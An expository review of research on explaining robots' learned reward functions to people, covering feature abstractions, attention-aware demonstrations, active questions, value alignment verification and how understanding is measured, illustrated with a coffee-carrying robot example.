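The robot that serves the user who hates cold coffee has weights of 1 for the upright cup, 2 for distance from the laptop and 5 for a short path. A visitor reads an explanation and concludes that the laptop matters most, then the short path, then the cup. She has two of the three pairs right. The union of her statements and the correct ones contains four statements, because it includes both her wrong statement and the correct version of it, so her feature-ranking score is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Asked for the best route,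 she demonstrates route B, which earns 5.5, although route A earns 5.8. If the worst route earns 1.8, her best-demonstration score is 1 − 0.3 ÷ 4 = 0.925.

The same misunderstanding loses her half the marks on one test but less than a tenth on the other, where the two routes happen to earn nearly the same reward. Common sense can also raise the second score, since someone who had read nothing would probably keep the cup level and avoid the laptop. A good demonstration therefore only shows that an explanation worked if people without it do worse, or if nobody could have guessed the reward.

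### Complete lists and shorter ones

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports the experiments that followed Sanneman and Shah's proposal. As the number of features in the reward grew, people understood it less and reported a higher workload. Giving them the reward information directly worked well regardless of the number of features, but giving them all or nearly all of it was associated with a higher workload. Abstractions, which merge related features, were second only to direct information in helping people understand the reward. When the reward was complicated, abstractions were also associated with a lower workload and better ratings.

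In the thesis, Sanneman also varied how many tasks the person had to do at once and how many agents shared the work. Together, the experiments again suggest a trade-off between complete information and workload. Abstractions were promising, but they had to suit the domain, the context and the user. People rated scenarios with more agents more favourably, and Sanneman suggests that several simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a complicated plan for fewer agents.

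An abstraction could hide a mistake the teacher needs to find. "Risk of a spill" sounds as if it takes the laptop into account, so the coffee user might approve it even if the robot had computed it from cup angle alone. The full list would show her that the laptop was missing, if she read all of it.

Other researchers have combined explanations instead of shortening them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* reports an experiment in which 124 non-experts tried to understand an agent playing a simple strategy game. Each participant saw saliency maps, bars that split the agent's predicted future reward into types, both, or neither. Only the group with both understood the agent significantly better than the group with neither. Similarly, Michaud and colleagues needed more than saliency maps to interpret a reward.

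Explaining a reward function through behaviour leaves more work to the viewer. *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024) is a thesis on teaching people an agent's reward function by showing them what the agent does. Viewers must infer the reward function through reasoning much like inverse reinforcement learning, so they face the same ambiguity as a robot learning a reward function from human behaviour.

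### Measuring what an abstraction leaves out

Designers usually choose abstractions by hand. Sanneman and colleagues generated them with the information bottleneck, a method that groups inputs so as to

maximise I(Y; Z) − β · I(X; Z)

X is the original features, Y is the reward and Z is the group that a person sees. I(Y; Z) measures how much information the groups give about the reward. I(X; Z), called complexity, measures how detailed the groups are, and β sets the penalty for detail. Another measure, distortion, is the average squared error when someone predicts the reward from the groups alone.

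Suppose a desk has four equally common zones with rewards of −1, −0.8, 0.6 and 1. Listing all four takes 2 bits and has no distortion. Merging the two bad zones and the two good ones takes 1 bit, and the best predictions are −0.9 and 0.8, so the distortion is 0.025. Merging the first zone with the third and the second with the fourth also takes 1 bit and gives an explanation that is just as easy to take in, but its distortion is 0.725, which makes it nearly useless.

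The researchers made explanations of both sorts on purpose, so that they could vary complexity and distortion separately. In an online experiment, 51 people saw heat maps of a five-by-five grid, divided into between one and eight regions. They ranked features by importance, drew the best path and filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about workload. Another 47 people did the same for rewards based on how much blue a colour contained, and had to collect coloured samples along a path. The table gives the rank correlations:

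| Reward | Feature ranking and distortion | Best demonstration and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random values | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, values that change gradually | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23, not significant |
| Colours, gradual | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24, not significant |
| Colours, in steps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18, not significant |

More distorted explanations left people with a worse idea of which features mattered. The link between complexity and workload was weaker. Of the four rewards analysed separately, only the random grid showed a significant link, although the researchers report one in both domains overall. In the colour task, better explanations did not reliably lead to better paths. Sanneman and colleagues suggest this was because the pictures in that task were more complicated, and people had to apply information from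 a colour chart to a separate map of samples.

Nobody could have guessed these rewards from common sense, so the grid results are good evidence that people learned from the explanations. But the two kinds of understanding can differ widely. With no distortion, the fitted lines for the grids predict a best-demonstration score of about 1 but a feature-ranking score of only 0.35. The two scales may not be comparable, but people evidently could find an excellent path without being able to rank the features well. A user who wants to correct the robot's weights needs the ranking. The participants only had to understand a finished reward and never taught the agent anything.

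### Telling the teacher which feature is unclear

A robot could use an explanation to ask for help. When the coffee user demonstrates a route, she may concentrate on keeping the cup level and pass the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, model this by giving every feature its own level of attention:

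P(demonstration) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢθᵢφᵢ)

θᵢ is the weight of a feature and φᵢ is its value. The new term βᵢ represents how consistently the person attends to the feature. If βᵢ is 0 for the laptop, a weight of 2 explains her demonstrations as well as a weight of −5.

The method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. For example, if three routes have laptop distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and upright-cup scores of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92, the variance is 0.09 for the distances and 0.0004 for the scores. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the algorithm compares each variance with those of simulated demonstrators who care about the feature and of others who ignore it. A language model removes features that a typical person wouldn't care about in this task, and the algorithm picks the most probable set of neglected features from the rest. The robot then tells the user that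 it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

The algorithm also weights the two sets of demonstrations differently, relying on the new ones for the laptop and the old ones for everything else. This makes sense only if the user concentrated on the laptop when giving the new demonstrations.

In simulation, asking about the detected features recovered the reward faster than asking about random ones. Merker and colleagues then tested the explanations with 12 people, who guided a physical arm by hand. Each person worked under three conditions. The robot either asked for demonstrations without guidance, first performed the route it currently thought best, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers measured the change in normalised reward after the new demonstrations:

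| What the robot did before asking | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed its current best route | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

The differences between the explanation condition and the other two were highly significant, though 0.021 is a small gain on a scale from 0 to 1. But the algorithm applied the weighting only in the explanation condition. When the researchers switched it off there, the change was −0.017, no better than with no guidance. When they switched it on in all three conditions, the explanation condition still did best, but no difference was significant. The study therefore supports the combination of explanation and weighting, but does not show that the explanation led people to give demonstrations that taught the robot more.

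Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is legitimate only after an explanation, since otherwise the robot can't infer what the person was attending to, which is a fair reason to treat the two together. People's attention did seem to shift. Those given an explanation overwhelmingly reported emphasising the named feature, while those who had watched the robot's route often misidentified the problem. Demonstrations after an explanation also varied more on the other features, as one would expect if people had stopped concentrating on them. But the average on the named feature hardly changed. In the laptop task, it was 0.380 after an explanation and 0.378 without guidance.

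One reason may be that people understood the explanation in two ways. When they were told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some kept the arm as far away as they could, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer than before. The feature had a clear name and the participants already knew that the robot should stay away from the laptop, but they couldn't tell from the name what to demonstrate.

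The robot in this study always named the right feature, because the researchers supplied it. They had also told every participant which four things the robot should take into account. A household robot would sometimes name the wrong feature, and the experiment doesn't show what people would do then. Such a robot also couldn't name a feature missing from its list.

### Separating better questions from explanations

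*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two routes, so that a user who struggled to demonstrate something doesn't have to try again. The robot first uses its diagnosis of the first demonstrations to revise its beliefs about the weights. It keeps what it learned about well-taught features, starts afresh on neglected ones and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, which will usually be about two routes that differ in a neglected feature. The robot can also name that feature and ask the person to focus on it.

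Twelve people tried standard and corrected beliefs, each with and without explanations. For each of two tasks, they answered ten questions about simulated coffee routes. Corrected beliefs and explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, by similar amounts, and the two together worked best. This is stronger evidence for explanations than the earlier study's, because explanations helped even when the questions came from standard beliefs.

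The study still doesn't isolate what people understood. As Merker and colleagues describe the method, an explanation affects the algorithm as well as the person, because the algorithm then treats the person's answers as depending only on the named feature. No condition separates these two effects. The researchers again supplied the correct diagnosis, and a simulated teacher gave the initial demonstrations.

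The participants' opinions followed a different pattern from the rewards:

| Condition | Workload (0–100) | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard beliefs | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Corrected beliefs | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Standard beliefs, explanation | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Corrected beliefs, explanation | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Explanations made the questions easier to answer, clarified their purpose and lowered the workload. They didn't significantly affect whether people felt the questions covered what the robot needed to learn, and the differences in rank were not significant either. Correcting the robot's beliefs improved the reward, but people didn't find the questions any easier, clearer or less tiring, so they apparently couldn't tell that the questions had improved.

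Focusing on one feature for too long can also do harm. When only one feature was neglected, simulated users who followed the explanations taught the robot quickly at first, but then the learned reward got worse. Their answers gave the robot a lot of information about the laptop but none about how to balance it against keeping the cup upright. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritize the named feature over the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this on people.

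### Testing a robot without reading its reward

A driving examiner doesn't need to know how a learner's mind works. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, propose a similar exam for robots, a short set of questions that tells a person whether a robot's behaviour suits her values. They call a policy π aligned to within ε if, in every state s,

V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε

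Here V* is the value of the best possible behaviour and V^π is the value of the robot's behaviour, both measured by the person's reward. When ε is 0, everything the robot might choose to do must be among the best options for her.

The exam can consist of choices between routes. The original coffee user prefers route B to route A. B is better by 0.6 on laptop distance and worse by 0.3 on path shortness, so a robot agrees with her if

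0.6 · w(laptop) − 0.3 · w(path) > 0

A robot with her weights of 2 and 1 passes, and so does one with weights of 1 and 1. The robot that weights cold coffee heavily, with weights of 2 and 5, gets −0.3 and fails. A robot can pass with weights that differ from hers, as long as they lead to the right behaviour. The inequality has to be strict because a robot with all its weights at zero would rate both routes equally and might take the wrong one. Enough well-chosen questions of this kind define the whole set of acceptable weights, and the same exam then works for any robot.

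Brown and colleagues prove that an efficient test exists if the tester can ask for the robot's weights, its rewards, its estimates of value or its preferences between routes. If she can only watch its actions, exact verification is impossible in general. But they also prove that two test environments can be enough to verify a robot's behaviour across an infinite family of environments if the tester can design them herself.

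These guarantees assume that the robot acts rationally and that its reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the person's. The coffee robot with no laptop feature breaks the second assumption. Its weight of −3 on path shortness makes it prefer B to A, so it answers the question above correctly for the wrong reason. A question about a room without a laptop would reveal the problem, but only if the tester thought to ask it. Brown and colleagues point out that the features can be complicated ones learned by a network. The guarantees then hold only if the person's own reward is a weighted sum of those features, which is again the problem of misaligned representations. The strongest results also require the person to know her reward explicitly. For people who can only say which of two behaviours they prefer, the paper offers an approximate method and tests it in a driving simulation.

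*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same question for the person who writes or selects the reward, with a measure of how accurately the reward encodes a stakeholder's preferences. Both kinds of check could be useful where nobody can read the features. The coffee user would learn from a failed exam that something was wrong, but a readable list of features would give her a better idea of what to teach next.

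### From liking an explanation to understanding the reward

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation is clear or helpful. Their answers matter because people are unlikely to use a tool they dislike, but such answers are poor evidence of understanding. In the study with the physical arm, five people preferred the named feature, five preferred watching the robot's route and two preferred no guidance. Those who preferred the route said it gave them something concrete to repair, but people who watched it often misidentified what needed repairing.

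*The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study Measuring Diverse Explainability* (Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay, 2023) measured preference and performance separately. Explanation types differed significantly in how people ranked them and in how often people followed the AI when they shouldn't have. Some participants strongly preferred explanations that the group as a whole did not, so the researchers argue against giving everyone the majority's favourite.

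Questionnaires can also measure "understanding" in a narrower sense than the word suggests. *Asking Smarter Questions* measured it by whether participants agreed that they understood what each question was meant to find out and disagreed that the questions seemed random. A participant could give the top rating without being able to state a single weight. Likewise, the people who rated FLEX highly for understanding their intent never saw its features.

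Most of the methods for learning readable features have had even less testing on people. In the studies described so far, this is how researchers checked readability:

| Methods | What people did | How researchers checked readability |
|---|---|---|
| Lists and abstractions of named features | Ranked features and demonstrated behaviour | Scored people's answers |
| Saliency maps and reward bars for a game agent | Tried to work out how the agent behaves | Scored people's answers |
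| Features that people teach (FERL, calibrated features) | Taught features, then inspected them | Asked whether the features looked right |
| Spaces learned from similarity or browsing (SIRL, CLEA) | Supplied training data | Calculated distances between examples, for CLEA only |
| Features that a language model names | Typed corrections and rated the robot | Inspected names and code themselves |
| Trees, programs and formulas | Chose between behaviours, for some trees | Read the rewards themselves |
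| Concept scores and rubrics | Supplied some of the preferences and rubrics | Measured accuracy, often with a language model as judge |
| Sparse autoencoders | Supplied preferences | Had a language model label and rate the features |
| Counterfactuals and feedback on explanations | Supplied preferences for some reward models | Used networks, simulated testers or automatic scores |

Automatic scores are easy to compute and repeat, and they can rule out an explanation that is unfaithful to the reward, but they don't measure whether a person would read it correctly. A language model may describe a feature consistently in words that people misunderstand, just as the participants misunderstood "distance to the laptop".

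Researchers could test this without a robot or a new reward model. They could show people the labels and weights of SARM, the reward model built on a sparse autoencoder, along with pairs of answers, and ask which answer in each pair scores higher. One pair might differ only in a closing offer to answer further questions, which can activate the feature labelled "ethical considerations". People who trusted that label would probably expect both answers to score the same, no matter how clear they found the label.
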